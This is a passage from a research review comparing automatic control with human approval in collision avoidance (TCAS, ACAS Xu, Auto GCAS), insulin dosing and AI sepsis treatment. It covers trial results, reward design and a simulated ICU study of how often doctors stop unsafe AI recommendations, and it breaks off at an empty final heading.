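Automatic response works less well in the encounters that confuse pilots most. In *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, Pritchett and Fleming (2013) put airline pilots in a flight simulator connected to a simulated air traffic control system, with busy traffic arriving at Dallas–Fort Worth, and asked them to use their best judgement. On average, pilots complied for 96.6% of the duration of a resolution advisory, but they complied fully in only 68% of runs. A training programme helped, but changes to the traffic display had no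 significant effect.

Pritchett and Fleming found that automatic response increased full compliance overall but greatly reduced compliance with crossing climbs, in which an aircraft climbs through the altitude of the traffic it is avoiding. A crossing climb can look to the pilot like flying towards the danger, but it may still be the best manoeuvre, for example if the other aircraft is descending fast enough to be well below by the time their paths cross.

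Pritchett (2014), in *Can we automate compliance to Collision Avoidance resolution advisories?*, reports that pilots in an earlier simulator study let the autopilot fly the resolution advisory in 83% of runs. Those who disconnected it had generally received confusing guidance from TCAS and conflicting instructions from a controller, much like the Tupolev's crew. *Attempting to automate compliance to aircraft collision avoidance advisories* (2016) likewise found that pilots disengaged the function in some of the situations where they had historically failed to comply by hand.

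Making the RA automatic mostly helps with pilots who are slow or imprecise, and helps less with those who think the instruction is wrong. A right to override protects against bad instructions only if pilots can recognise them, and some good instructions, such as a crossing climb, look bad. The 47°F chiller setting in Luo and colleagues' trial raised the same problem, but an operator had plenty of time to investigate it.

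The automation also created some new work. After the conflict, pilots had trouble remembering their previous autopilot modes and the speeds or altitudes the controller had assigned, because the automatic manoeuvre had in effect erased those settings. The mode the autopilot then selected was not always suitable for returning to the assigned route.

### ACAS Xu and aircraft without a pilot on board

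ACAS Xu adapts ACAS X to large unmanned aircraft and can recommend turns as well as climbs and descents. Its designers had a stronger reason to allow automatic response, because the pilot is on the ground and the radio link adds a delay and may fail. With a 3-second communication delay, an aircraft climbing at 1,500 feet per minute loses 75 feet of separation. If the link fails, the aircraft cannot carry out a manoeuvre that needs the pilot's approval.

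While the standards were still in development, Londner and Moss expected unmanned aircraft to use a mixture of automatic and manual responses. ACAS Xu is also the closest this technology comes to a learned policy. Researchers have trained neural networks to imitate an early version of its very large table. The networks use less memory than the table but can introduce errors that it didn't have. Other researchers have used these networks to try out methods for proving that a neural network always obeys a given safety property.

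Automatic response does not always help. Smith et al. (2023) tested ACAS Xr, the version for helicopters and similar aircraft, in a NASA simulator at different levels of automation and found no measurable difference in performance. The helicopter pilots began to respond to every RA within the expected 5 seconds, so there was little delay for automation to remove. Pilots in an experiment about collision alerts are probably more prepared to respond than a crew who might not see an RA for years.

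### Auto GCAS: taking control at the last moment

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) prevents fighter jets from flying into the ground. The US Air Force had already equipped its F-16s with pull-up warnings, but these did not reduce the rate of such accidents. A pilot who has lost consciousness in a hard turn cannot respond to a warning, and a disoriented pilot may not believe it.

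Auto GCAS compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the aircraft level and pulls up, then returns control to the pilot. Its designers worked to three requirements, in this order:

1. Do no harm.
2. Do not impede the pilot.
3. Avoid collisions.

Preventing ground collisions comes last among the design priorities because fighter pilots often fly close to the ground deliberately and would switch off a system that kept interrupting them. Auto GCAS therefore waits until a pilot who was aware of the danger would already have acted. To limit interruptions, the designers accept that it will miss some accidents, such as those where the map or the aircraft's estimated position is wrong.

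Auto GCAS can wait this long only because no pilot has to respond. TCAS has to allow 5 seconds for the pilot's reaction and several more for the manoeuvre, so it issues many resolution advisories in situations that would have resolved themselves. Auto GCAS can leave the pilot in control during those seconds, so in this respect direct control interferes with the pilot less than advice does.

In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in an F-16 during training over Arizona. His instructor radioed him to recover, but he couldn't respond. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out of its dive. In July 2019, Lockheed Martin, which builds the F-16, credited the system with saving eight pilots and seven aircraft since it entered service in 2014. The manufacturer has an interest in that count, which depends on a judgement about what would have happened without the system. That judgement is fairly easy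 when an unconscious pilot is diving towards the ground. It is much harder for an RA, because most aircraft that receive one would have missed each other anyway.

Terrain also doesn't manoeuvre or receive instructions from a controller, so the success of Auto GCAS doesn't show that automatic avoidance between aircraft would work equally well. Airbus' autopilot mode and ACAS Xu have to predict what another aircraft will do, and a pilot or controller may have information about its intended flight path that these systems lack.

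### When a pilot should refuse

The rules still allow pilots to refuse an RA. IATA tells crews to follow an RA immediately unless doing so would jeopardise the safety of the aircraft. A pilot may know, for example, that the aircraft would hit a hill if it descended or that a damaged engine can't support a climb. In the simulations by Smith et al., pilots most often stopped complying because they judged that they were too close to the ground to keep descending. Stall and terrain warnings also take priority over TCAS.

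Seeing the other aircraft is a weaker reason to decline a resolution advisory. US crews may decline one if they have definitely identified the aircraft that caused it and can stay safely clear of that aircraft. But IFATCA warns pilots not to assume that the aircraft they can see is the one on the display, and a crew has only seconds to check. Under the present rule, a controller's instruction is not a sufficient reason to decline an advisory.

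Pilots can decide in advance to switch TCAS to a mode that gives only traffic advisories, which is appropriate in some conditions, such as after an engine failure. They can also select this mode by mistake and lose protection. In 14 days of recordings, Michalski and Drozdowski found 696 airline flights out of 122,068 in this mode for at least 5 minutes at or above 10,000 feet, and they believe most of the crews had selected it in error. Crews may not notice the error because other traffic still appears on the display.

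TCAS is designed not to give resolution advisories (RAs), which tell pilots how to manoeuvre, below about 1,000 feet. Airbus' automatic mode has the same restriction. On 29 January 2025, an airliner and an Army helicopter collided below that height near Reagan National Airport in Washington, and 67 people died. The airliner's crew had received a traffic advisory about 20 seconds earlier, but TCAS could not issue an RA.

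When TCAS does give instructions, the evidence suggests that pilots err mostly by rejecting good advice or following it too weakly. Bad RAs are rare enough that catching them prevents little harm, while wrongly rejecting a good one can kill hundreds of people. However, no study here measures how often pilots catch bad RAs, because radar data can't show which refusals were justified. The case for automatic response is therefore strongest when pilots are late, imprecise or unconscious, and weaker when they know about terrain or damage that the system doesn't take into account.

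## Insulin dosing: advice to doctors and patients, and closed-loop pumps

Researchers have tested both advisory and closed-loop insulin systems in randomised trials with patients. Advisory systems recommend doses for a doctor or patient to approve. Closed-loop systems connect a glucose sensor to an insulin pump, and a program adjusts the dose without anyone's approval. The closed-loop trials are encouraging, but engineers designed most of the controllers in them by hand.

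### Delayed insulin and unequal harms

A continuous glucose monitor, a small sensor worn on the body, takes a reading every few minutes, but a dose of insulin under the skin keeps lowering glucose for hours. A controller that reacts only to the latest reading will therefore give too much insulin.

Suppose a patient's glucose is 240 mg/dL, the target is 120, and each unit of insulin lowers glucose by 40, spread evenly over four hours. (Real insulin acts less evenly.) The right dose is 3 units. An hour later, glucose has dropped to 210. A controller that ignores the 2.25 units still to act will give another 2.25, and glucose will fall to 30, which can be fatal. If the controller tracks the active insulin, known as *insulin on board*, it will give nothing more, and glucose will fall to 120.

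Too little insulin causes high blood glucose, which mostly damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves over years. A complete lack of insulin can do harm much sooner by causing ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. Too much insulin causes low glucose (hypoglycaemia), which can make someone confused or unconscious within the hour. Doctors call hypoglycaemia severe when the patient needs another person's help.

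Most trials report *time in range*, the share of time that glucose spends between 70 and 180 mg/dL (3.9 to 10.0 mmol/L).

### How a reward can hide dangerous lows

If a learned policy is rewarded for time in range, every minute outside the range counts equally, whether glucose is mildly high or dangerously low. In a 30-day month, an hour at 40 mg/dL lowers time in range by only 0.14 percentage points. A policy that causes one such hour every month but also prevents eight hours of mild highs scores about 1 point higher than a policy that does neither.

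Penalising lows more heavily helps only if the penalty grows with their depth. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, used a reward that depends on the glucose level b:

- if b is below 70, the reward is −1;
- otherwise it is 1 − min(15.5, risk(b)) / 7.75, where risk(b) = 10 · [1.509 · ((ln b)^1.084 − 5.381)]².

(The paper's printed formula has a bracket in a different place, which would make the reward −1 at every level. This is the standard form of the risk function.)

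| Glucose, mg/dL | Reward |
|---|---|
| 40 | −1 |
| 69 | −1 |
| 112 | +1 |
| 180 | 0 |
| 220 or more | −1 |

The policy therefore receives no larger a penalty for a reading of 40 than for one of 69 or 220, though 40 is far more dangerous than either. Wang and colleagues used another safeguard in training, a second objective that penalised the policy for departing from the doses doctors had given. This keeps the policy close to ordinary practice but also limits how far it can improve on that practice.

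### When doctors approve the dose

Wang and colleagues trained their system on the records of 12,981 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes, whose bodies usually still make some insulin but respond to it poorly. They trained one model to predict a patient's glucose, then used it to simulate patients while training the policy. The model's predictions were off by an average of 38 mg/dL in the internal test, so the simulation was fairly rough.

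The researchers first compared the system's doses with those of a panel of three specialists. The system's doses differed from the panel's by an average of 1.18 units, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors and 0.95 for senior ones. In about 81% of cases, the system changed the dose in the same direction as the panel and came within 20% of the panel's dose.

In the trial that followed, 16 inpatients were treated using its dose recommendations for up to five days. The doctor in charge confirmed the regimen twice a day and could reject any recommendation. Doctors adopted 90.2% of the recommendations. Time in range rose from 61.4% in the first 24 hours to 85.5% in the last, while time with glucose below 70 mg/dL stayed at just over 1%. No patient had severe hypoglycemia.

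Average glucose fell by about 45 mg/dL, from 200 to 155, but the trial had no comparison group, and people in hospital on standard meals would probably have improved anyway. To calculate the sample size, the researchers had assumed from earlier data that doctors adjusting insulin themselves would achieve about the same fall. The trial therefore shows that the advice was usable, but not that it was better than ordinary care.

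In *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested a system from the same hospital group, which they don't describe as reinforcement learning. They randomly assigned 149 inpatients with type 2 diabetes at three Chinese hospitals to five days of insulin dosing guided by either the system's advice or senior specialists. Time in range was 76.4% with the system and 73.6% with the specialists. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was −2.7 to 8.0 percentage points, which was above the preset non-inferiority limit of −6. Patients spent 3.3% of the time between 54 and 70 mg/dL with the system and 3.1% with the specialists, and neither group had any severe hypoglycemia.

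Doctors reviewed the recommendations on their morning rounds and adopted 752 of 760, or 98.9%. Ying and colleagues treat this as a sign of the system's clinical usefulness. Like any approval rate, it is weak evidence of how well the doctors were checking, but if 5% of the recommendations were bad, they caught at most 8 of 38. Patients received almost the same doses as they would have without an approval step, so the trial was close to a test of the program setting doses itself, with one decision a day. The approval step could have mattered only if some of the eight rejected doses were very dangerous.

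Doctors may also become more willing to approve plans with practice. Before their trial, Wang and colleagues asked three endocrinologists to review 40 of the system's plans at the bedside, and again at least two weeks later. The doctors adopted 77.5% of the plans the second time, a clear increase. Wang and colleagues attribute this to growing trust, but habituation would produce the same increase, and there is no way to tell which it was without an independent assessment of each plan.

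Some developers don't even record how often doctors approve the AI's recommendations. *AI-driven personalised management platform enhances glycaemic control and remission rates*, a study of AI-written diabetes plans, reports that the researchers did not track acceptances and rejections separately because doctors could accept a plan with a single click.

In *Insulin dose optimization using an automated artificial intelligence-based decision support system* (2020), Nimri and colleagues tested the DreaMed Advisor, a program that reviews data from a patient's pump and sensor and recommends new pump settings. For six months, 108 people with type 1 diabetes, aged 10 to 21, had their insulin adjusted every three weeks, half on the program's advice and half by specialist physicians. According to the NextDREAM Consortium's announcement, *Nature Medicine publishes results reporting equal clinical outcome*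 (2020), the program was not inferior to the physicians on time in range or on time below 54 mg/dL. HbA1c, a blood measure of average glucose over the past few months, fell by 0.32 percentage points with the program and 0.19 with the physicians.

The consortium's announcement does not identify who approved each change or report how often anyone altered the advice. It reports that 85% of the physicians who used the program wanted to continue. The review *Transparency and Validity of Artificial Intelligence Applications in Pediatric Diabetes* adds that severe adverse events were less frequent with the program, and that its developers have not fully disclosed the algorithm.

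### When patients approve the dose

People with diabetes make most dosing decisions themselves, several times a day, and they don't defer to advice as readily as the hospital doctors did. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* describes a trial by Unsworth and colleagues of a calculator that adapts its mealtime doses using similar past cases. Each participant used it for 12 weeks and an ordinary calculator for another 12. They accepted 78.7% of the adaptive calculator's doses and 93.5% of the ordinary one's, and when they departed from the recommended dose, they reduced it by more with the adaptive calculator. The change in time spent in the target glucose range did not differ significantly between the two.

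The trial can't show whether the adaptive calculator was no better than the ordinary one or whether its users rejected the doses that would have helped. Patients who fear a low have good reason to cut an unfamiliar dose, even if it means a few hours of high glucose. Simulations often leave out this behavior. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, for example, assumes that patients always follow the recommended action.

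Less frequent advice has done better in at least one trial. *A Bayesian decision support system for automated insulin doses* reports on 84 adults with type 1 diabetes who injected their insulin. Half received weekly recommendations through an app, and half used an ordinary calculator. After 12 weeks, HbA1c had fallen from 8.6% in both groups to 8.1% with the recommendations and 8.5% without them. Nobody reported severe hypoglycemia. But an earlier system that gave both real-time advice and longer-term adjustments did not significantly increase time in range, according to the review *Utility and precision evidence of technology*.

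### Pumps that act by themselves

Brown, Kovatchev, Beck and their colleagues (2019) ran the main trial of direct control, which tested Control-IQ, a closed-loop system made by Tandem Diabetes Care. They randomly assigned 168 people with type 1 diabetes, aged 14 to 71, to Control-IQ or to a pump and a glucose sensor without automatic control. The trial lasted six months, and the participants lived at home without remote monitoring.

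| Result over six months | Closed loop | Pump and sensor only |
|---|---|---|
| Time in range | 71% | 59% |
| Time below 70 mg/dL | 1.58% | 2.25% |
| Time below 54 mg/dL | 0.29% | 0.35% |
| Severe lows | 0 | 0 |
| Ketoacidosis | 1 | 0 |

After adjustment for differences at the start, the closed loop increased time in range by 11 percentage points, or 2.6 hours a day, and reduced time below 70 mg/dL by 13 minutes a day. It reduced both high and low glucose, so it was not simply giving more insulin. Tandem supplied the equipment and several researchers had financial ties to device companies, but public money paid for the trial.

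The advantage was largest at night, when time in range was 76% with the closed loop and 59% without it. The algorithm targets a lower glucose level in the second half of the night, while patients are asleep. If they had to approve each adjustment, most of the overnight ones would never happen.

The absence of severe lows is only limited evidence of safety. The closed-loop group was followed for about 56 patient-years, and with no events in that time, the true rate could still be as high as about 5 per 100 patient-years, at 95% confidence. For the 75 people who received the system's advice in Ying and colleagues' five-day trial, the same calculation gives a limit of about 3 severe lows per patient per year, so that trial was unlikely to detect a rare danger.

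Average glucose control can also improve while severe lows still happen. Brown and colleagues mention a 12-week trial of a different closed-loop algorithm in which time in range was 9.2 percentage points higher than with a pump and sensor alone, and time below 70 mg/dL was 2.4 percentage points lower. But five severe lows occurred in the closed-loop group.

More recent evidence shows a benefit in type 2 diabetes too. *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes* (Ali, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten randomised trials with 786 people and found that closed-loop delivery increased time in range by 22 percentage points, or more than five hours a day, compared with conventional delivery.

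### Engineered and learned controllers

Pump controllers are mostly engineered. *GUIDE* identifies two conventional designs as an important foundation of automated insulin delivery. A PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller computes the dose from the gap e between glucose and its target:

dose = K₁·e + K₂·(sum of past gaps) + K₃·(rate of change of e)

Engineers choose the three constants. Model predictive control (MPC) instead uses equations for how insulin and food affect glucose. It predicts the next few hours under many possible dosing plans, picks the best plan, gives only its first dose, and starts again at the next reading. Both designs can be adjusted to the individual patient, but neither learns its strategy by trial and error.

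Control-IQ is one of the engineered systems. It descends from a research system from the University of Virginia, and Brown and colleagues describe it as a set of designed parts, including a safety module for low blood glucose, automatic correction doses and an overnight schedule. Its success is therefore evidence that direct control of insulin can work, but not that a policy trained on a reward would do as well.

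Wang and colleagues took reinforcement learning beyond simulators in a trial where a doctor had to confirm the doses. In the pump research that *GUIDE* surveys, one group trained dosing policies on past patient records to avoid the risk of experimenting on people. Another combined a learned policy with a glucose predictor that infers when the patient has eaten.

Designers of learned controllers also tend to add checks. In *Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* (2025), a learned policy proposes a dose and a separate neural network forecasts its effect. If the forecast looks unsafe, an optimisation step corrects the dose. Fixed physiological limits also apply. This works like a shield, but the forecast is learned too, so only the fixed limits are independent of the training data.

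### Limits, faults and manual mode

The simplest limit is a cap on the size of a dose or on the total over some period. A cap slows the harm from a wrong decision, which gives the sensor more time to show that something is wrong, but it also restricts large doses that the patient needs. A minimum wait between doses works similarly. The simulator in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* enforces 60 minutes between mealtime or correction doses, which would have prevented a quick second dose in the example above, though not one exactly an hour later.

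A pump that suspends on a predicted low stops delivering insulin before glucose leaves the target range, because insulin already under the skin will keep lowering glucose after delivery stops. Brown and colleagues note that the comparison group's pumps lacked this feature, which other trials had found to reduce lows. Some of Control-IQ's advantage may therefore come from this feature alone. A short suspension usually does the patient little harm, but a long one can lead to ketoacidosis.

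A software error discovered in March 2019, during the trial, in some cases stopped insulin for up to several hours or gave a wrong dose when delivery restarted. The researchers suspended the automatic mode as a precaution, and 33 patients ran their pumps manually for up to four weeks until an update was ready. No serious harm resulted. Unlike a doctor's mistake, which usually affects one patient, a fault in a controller can affect everyone who uses it.

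Manual mode was an acceptable fallback because the patients knew how to use a pump, and the trial gives a rough idea of how much worse patients do in it. The comparison group was in effect on manual mode for six months, spent 59% of the time in range and had no severe lows. In the closed-loop group, the median patient used the closed loop 90% of the time and so relied on manual mode for more than two hours a day.

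Harm can also occur during the fallback, when the closed loop is not operating. *Fully automated closed-loop glucose control compared with standard insulin therapy* reports on 26 people with type 2 diabetes on dialysis. Time in a narrower range, 100 to 180 mg/dL, was 52.8% with the closed loop and 37.7% with standard treatment. The only severe episode of low blood glucose happened during the closed-loop period, while the loop was not operating.

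No limit on doses can prevent some other failures. The one case of ketoacidosis in Brown and colleagues' trial came from a failed infusion set, the tube and needle that carry insulin into the body. When the set fails, the patient can receive no insulin even if the controller orders the right dose. Patients have to notice such failures, change the equipment and keep the sensor working.

Most closed loops also leave meals to the patient. Food raises glucose faster than injected insulin can lower it, so the patient tells the pump about a meal and takes a dose for it, usually beforehand. In these *hybrid* systems, the pump controls the background insulin directly, while the patient decides on the largest doses of the day. If the patient forgets to report a meal, the controller can only partly correct for it afterwards.

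Fully closed loops don't require patients to give themselves mealtime doses. The dialysis trial used one, and Daly, Boughton and colleagues (2023) tested the same system over eight weeks in *Fully automated closed-loop insulin delivery in adults with type 2 diabetes*. Most of the dialysis patients reported spending less time managing their diabetes, according to the review *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes*. That time is part of r, the cost of review, which the glucose results don't measure.

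### Why the results can't settle the choice

Time in range was higher in Ying and colleagues' trial of advice (76.4%) than in Brown and colleagues' trial of a pump (71%), but the trials differ in almost every other respect, so this doesn't show that advice works better.

| Trial | Patients | How often the system could change the dose | Length | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NextDREAM Consortium | Type 1, aged 10–21 | Every three weeks | 6 months | Specialist physicians |
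| Wang and colleagues | Type 2, in hospital | Doctors confirmed twice a day | Up to 5 days | No other group |
| Ying and colleagues | Type 2, in hospital | Once a day | 5 days | Senior specialists |
| Brown and colleagues | Type 1, at home | Continuously | 6 months | Pump and sensor without automation |

The comparison groups matter most. The advice trials with a comparison group tested whether a program could match a specialist, while the pump trial tested whether automation improved on patients managing their own pumps. Even a trial with both kinds of treatment can change several things at once. *Automated basal insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections in type 1 diabetes* (Jendle, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared people on an automated pump with people on injections, so the groups differed in equipment as well as in who or what decided the dose.

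A fair test would give everyone the same pump, sensor and algorithm, and randomise only whether a correction dose takes effect automatically or waits for approval. To keep the number of decisions equal, the algorithm could propose at most one correction an hour in either case. Each patient could try both in turn, as in Daly and colleagues' trial. Researchers would need to record every rejected or unanswered request, especially at night, and have specialists judge the proposed doses without seeing the patient's answer. They could then estimate how often patients catch wrong doses and how often they reject correct ones, though deliberate errors could be tested only in a simulator.

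Such a trial could measure time in range with a few hundred people, but comparing rates of severe lows would take far more. If severe lows occurred 5 times per 100 patient-years under one arrangement and half as often under the other, a simple comparison of two separate groups would need about 940 patient-years in each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is roughly 17 times what Brown and colleagues' closed-loop group provided.

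## Sepsis treatment: do doctors stop unsafe doses?

Researchers planted dangerous recommendations in a simulated intensive care unit to see how many doctors would stop them. The simulated patients had sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors treat sepsis with antibiotics, fluids given through a drip to restore blood volume, and vasopressors, which narrow the blood vessels to raise blood pressure. Too little fluid or vasopressor can leave organs short of blood. Too much fluid builds up in the body and can make organs fail, while too much vasopressor can cause bleeding or a stroke.

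Nobody knows the best doses for a given sepsis patient. A glucose reading shows within hours whether an insulin dose was about right, but a patient with sepsis may die weeks after dozens of treatment decisions. It is therefore hard to judge either a policy's recommendation or a doctor's decision to reject it.

### How the AI Clinician learned its doses

The AI Clinician is a learned policy for fluids and vasopressors that Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018. It learned only from hospital records and never treated a patient. Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, rebuilt it from newer records of 18,143 patients. The method has five steps:

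1. Divide each patient's stay into four-hour intervals, and summarise the vital signs, laboratory results and treatments in each.
2. Use a clustering program to sort these summaries into 750 groups of similar ones. Each group is a state.
3. Divide the doses of each drug into five levels, which gives 25 possible actions.
4. Estimate from the records how often each action in each state led to each possible next state.
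5. Give a reward of +100 if the patient survives and −100 if the patient dies, then calculate the policy that earns the most reward on average.

Step 5 uses dynamic programming, as ACAS X does. Engineers wrote ACAS X's probabilities into a model of aircraft encounters, but the AI Clinician's come from what happened to patients whose treatments doctors had chosen. If doctors gave high doses mainly to patients who looked very ill, and the records don't show how ill they looked, the high doses will seem to cause deaths.

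### Estimating survival without treating anyone

The developers could not observe what would have happened to patients under the policy, so they used *weighted importance sampling*. This method averages the outcomes of past patients, but gives more weight to those whose doctors happened to do what the policy would have done. If π(a | s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s, and μ(a | s) is the same probability for the doctors, then patient i gets the weight

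wᵢ = product over all steps of π(a | s) / μ(a | s)

and the policy's estimated value is Σ wᵢGᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where Gᵢ is the patient's reward.

Sivaraman and colleagues obtained a value of 83.8 for their version, and Komorowski and colleagues had reported values between 80 and 90. If we ignore the discount on later rewards, values in that range would mean that 5–10% of patients died, compared with 22.5% in the original records.

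Such an estimate can depend on very few patients. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2017), which evaluates an earlier policy for the same drugs, notes that if a policy always picks a single action, a patient's weight falls to zero as soon as the doctor does something different. A typical stay in the AI Clinician's data lasts about 14 steps. If doctors had a 50% chance of agreeing with the policy at each step, only about one patient in 16,000 would match it throughout. Giving the policy a small chance of choosing other actions keeps the weights above zero, but a handful of patients can still dominate the average.

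The patients whose treatment matches the policy may also be unusual. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) gives the example of a policy that never treats critically ill patients. Suppose 40 of 100 patients are mildly ill and receive no drugs, and 2 of them die. The other 60 are severely ill and all receive drugs, and 20 die. If each survival counts as 100 and each death as -100, the doctors' average is 56. A policy of giving nobody drugs matches only the 40 mild cases, so its estimated value is 90. That estimate doesn't include what would happen to severely ill patients without drugs, because the doctors treated all of them.

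### The objections and the replies

Jeter and colleagues raised this problem in a 2019 critique of the AI Clinician. In their analysis, a policy of giving no drugs usually scored higher than the doctors' treatment. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues accept that the method evaluates a no-drug policy only on the healthiest patients, but deny that this explains their own result. They argue that if it did, the AI Clinician would mostly recommend no treatment, whereas it recommends more vasopressor and less fluid than doctors give. They add that the doctors' treatment was closer to the no-drug policy than the AI Clinician's was, yet scored lowest of the three.

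This reply rules out the crudest form of the bias, but not subtler ones. *How Consistent Are Clinicians?* (Park, Sivaraman and Perer, 2024) summarises another of Jeter's objections. For severely ill patients, the treatments doctors usually choose have consistently low estimated values because many of these patients die. A rare treatment can have a high estimated value just because the few patients who received it happened to survive. A program that searches for the highest value will tend to pick such treatments. Google's cooling system had the same problem, and discarded low-confidence actions.

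Komorowski and colleagues also guarded against this by allowing the policy only actions that doctors had taken relatively often. In 237 of the 750 states, nearly a third, 5% or fewer of the recorded decisions matched the recommended action.

The way the developers selected their policy could also have inflated its estimated value. According to *Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using prototype learning* (2021), they trained 500 policies on different splits of the data and kept the one that scored best on the test portion. Even if all 500 had been equally good, the luckiest would have scored about three standard deviations above the average. The developers also tested the policy on records from a second, much larger database, which guards against lucky selection. But both tests used past treatment decisions, so they could share the same biases.

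Komorowski and colleagues defend their patient model by using it to simulate 2.5 million stays under the doctors' treatment. The simulation predicted a mortality of 22.47%, almost exactly the real figure. However, the model could reproduce what happened under the doctors' choices and still be wrong about the different choices a new policy would make.

Jeter and colleagues also wanted the reward to reflect short-term aims, such as avoiding low blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues replied that survival to 90 days is what matters to patients, and that treatments which improve blood pressure or urine output can make long-term survival worse. They conceded that four-hour steps are coarse, but objected that the critique used a different model and included only patients who had received both drugs, which left out the difficult decision of whether to start a drug at all.

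Park and colleagues tested whether hospital records contain enough information to show which doses are better. They trained 81 models on data from 33,779 patients to predict how ill patients would be 6 to 18 hours later. Models given the doses patients would receive predicted little better than models without them, and shuffling the doses made little difference. Doctors' doses varied, but apparently not in ways that measurably affected the outcome. Better models might find an effect, but if these records contain none, no policy trained on them can reliably improve on the doctors.

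Komorowski and colleagues call the AI Clinician "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device and say it is intended to support doctors.

### Four hazards

*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) counts how often doctors and the policy chose treatments likely to be harmful given the patient's condition. The research team, which included several of the AI Clinician's developers, used expert opinion and earlier research to define four such combinations of condition and treatment.

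| Patient's condition | Treatment counted as unsafe | How often doctors chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure (below 55) | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 53.7% |
| High blood pressure (above 95) | Maximum vasopressor | 2.5% |
| Low blood pressure (55 or below) and low central venous pressure | No fluid | 53.8% |
| Normal or high blood pressure (75 or above), more than 10 litres of excess fluid, high central venous pressure | Maximum fluid | 37.4% |

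Blood pressure here is the average over a heartbeat, in mm Hg. Central venous pressure is the pressure in the large veins near the heart, a rough sign of how much fluid is in the circulation.

The policy chose the unsafe treatment less often than doctors in three of the four situations. The other situation (third row) was very rare and showed no clear difference. Over the whole dataset, doctors made 21,489 unsafe decisions, about 2.2% of the total, and the policy would have made 20,079.

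The researchers then retrained the policy with a 30-point penalty for each unsafe decision, an amount they found by trial and error. The new policy made 18,929 unsafe decisions, 12% fewer than the doctors but only 6% fewer than the original policy. A shield could have blocked all of them, since each of the four hazards is a simple condition on recorded measurements and a dose. According to the University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* (2022), Yan Jia, one of the researchers, had identified the policy's lack of fixed rules against obviously dangerous decisions as a potential hazard, but the retraining added only a penalty.

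However, blocking every such decision might have been too strict. Doctors left low blood pressure untreated more than half the time and tended to do so in patients who were otherwise less ill. They may therefore have tolerated it deliberately. Some patients, such as those with a brain injury, may need high blood pressure. A rule that ignored such cases could have a high false rejection rate.

Festor and colleagues also estimated each policy's value from the records, and got 0 for the doctors, 99.5 for the original policy and 90 for the retrained one. If survival still earned 100 points, 99.5 would mean that almost nobody died, which is hard to believe for sepsis and gives reason to doubt the estimates. The retrained policy's lower score is also hard to interpret, because its reward included the new penalties.

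### The simulated ward

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) asked 38 intensive care doctors to treat six simulated patients each, which gave 228 trials. The room had a mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and a screen with the AI's recommendations, and an experimenter played the nurse.

In each trial, the doctor examined the patient and chose a dose of fluid and vasopressor for the next hour. The screen then showed a recommendation with four kinds of explanation, and the doctor could change the doses or ask for a senior colleague's opinion (or a second opinion, if they were already senior). Finally, the doctor said whether they would stop the recommended treatment if it were about to be given automatically. The study therefore measured whether doctors would veto a system that controlled treatment directly, and they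 could disagree with a recommendation without thinking it dangerous enough to stop.

Each doctor saw four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones, for a total of 152 safe and 76 unsafe. The first recommendation was always safe, to build some trust. One unsafe recommendation was a large increase in vasopressor for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves.

| Result | Safe recommendation | Unsafe recommendation |
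|---|---|---|
| Doctor would stop it | 29% | 83% |
| Doctor asked for a second opinion after seeing it | 36% | 57% |
| Average change in fluid dose, ml per hour | 80 | 40 |
| Average change in vasopressor dose, mcg/kg/min | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Average number of times the doctor's gaze settled on the AI screen | 700 | 960 |

The catch rate was therefore 83% and the false rejection rate 29%. If requests for a second opinion also count as catches, the catch rate rises to 92%, leaving about six of the 76 unsafe recommendations that nobody stopped or questioned. The study's abstract compares this 92% with the 29% for safe recommendations, but the 29% doesn't include these requests, so 83% is the fairer figure to compare it with.

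Junior doctors, with less than five years in intensive care, asked for a second opinion more often than senior doctors (70% against 28%). If those requests count as dealing with an unsafe recommendation, the two groups did about equally well. Junior doctors therefore seem to depend more on having someone to ask, and finding someone may be difficult at night.

Doctors changed their own prescription in 46% of trials after seeing the AI's. Festor and colleagues measured influence as the share of the distance that doctors moved from their original dose towards the recommended one, and found no significant difference between safe and unsafe advice. A doctor could refuse a dangerous dose and still prescribe something closer to it than they had first intended, a kind of harm that a catch rate doesn't measure.

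### Where the doctors looked

Eye-tracking glasses recorded where the doctors looked, but the glasses worked properly for only 19 of the 38, and this group had a smaller share of senior doctors than the full sample. After a recommendation appeared, these doctors' gaze settled on the AI screen 37% more often when the recommendation was unsafe, so they seem to have noticed something odd.

The doctors did not look more at the explanations, though, or go back to the chart, the monitor or the mannequin to find out why the recommendation differed from their own. They apparently recognised unsafe doses by comparing them with the dose they already had in mind. This works well for a plainly absurd dose, but less well for a surprising dose that might be right, which would call for another look at the patient.

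After one of the two unsafe recommendations, the nurse made up to three scripted attempts to change the doctor's decision. These attempts failed in 36 of 38 cases. In the other two, junior doctors who had decided to stop the unsafe treatment agreed to let it go ahead. Two cases are too few to estimate how often this would happen, but on a real ward the person who approves a dose usually has colleagues around, who may be in a hurry or trust the system more.

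### How far the 83% can be trusted

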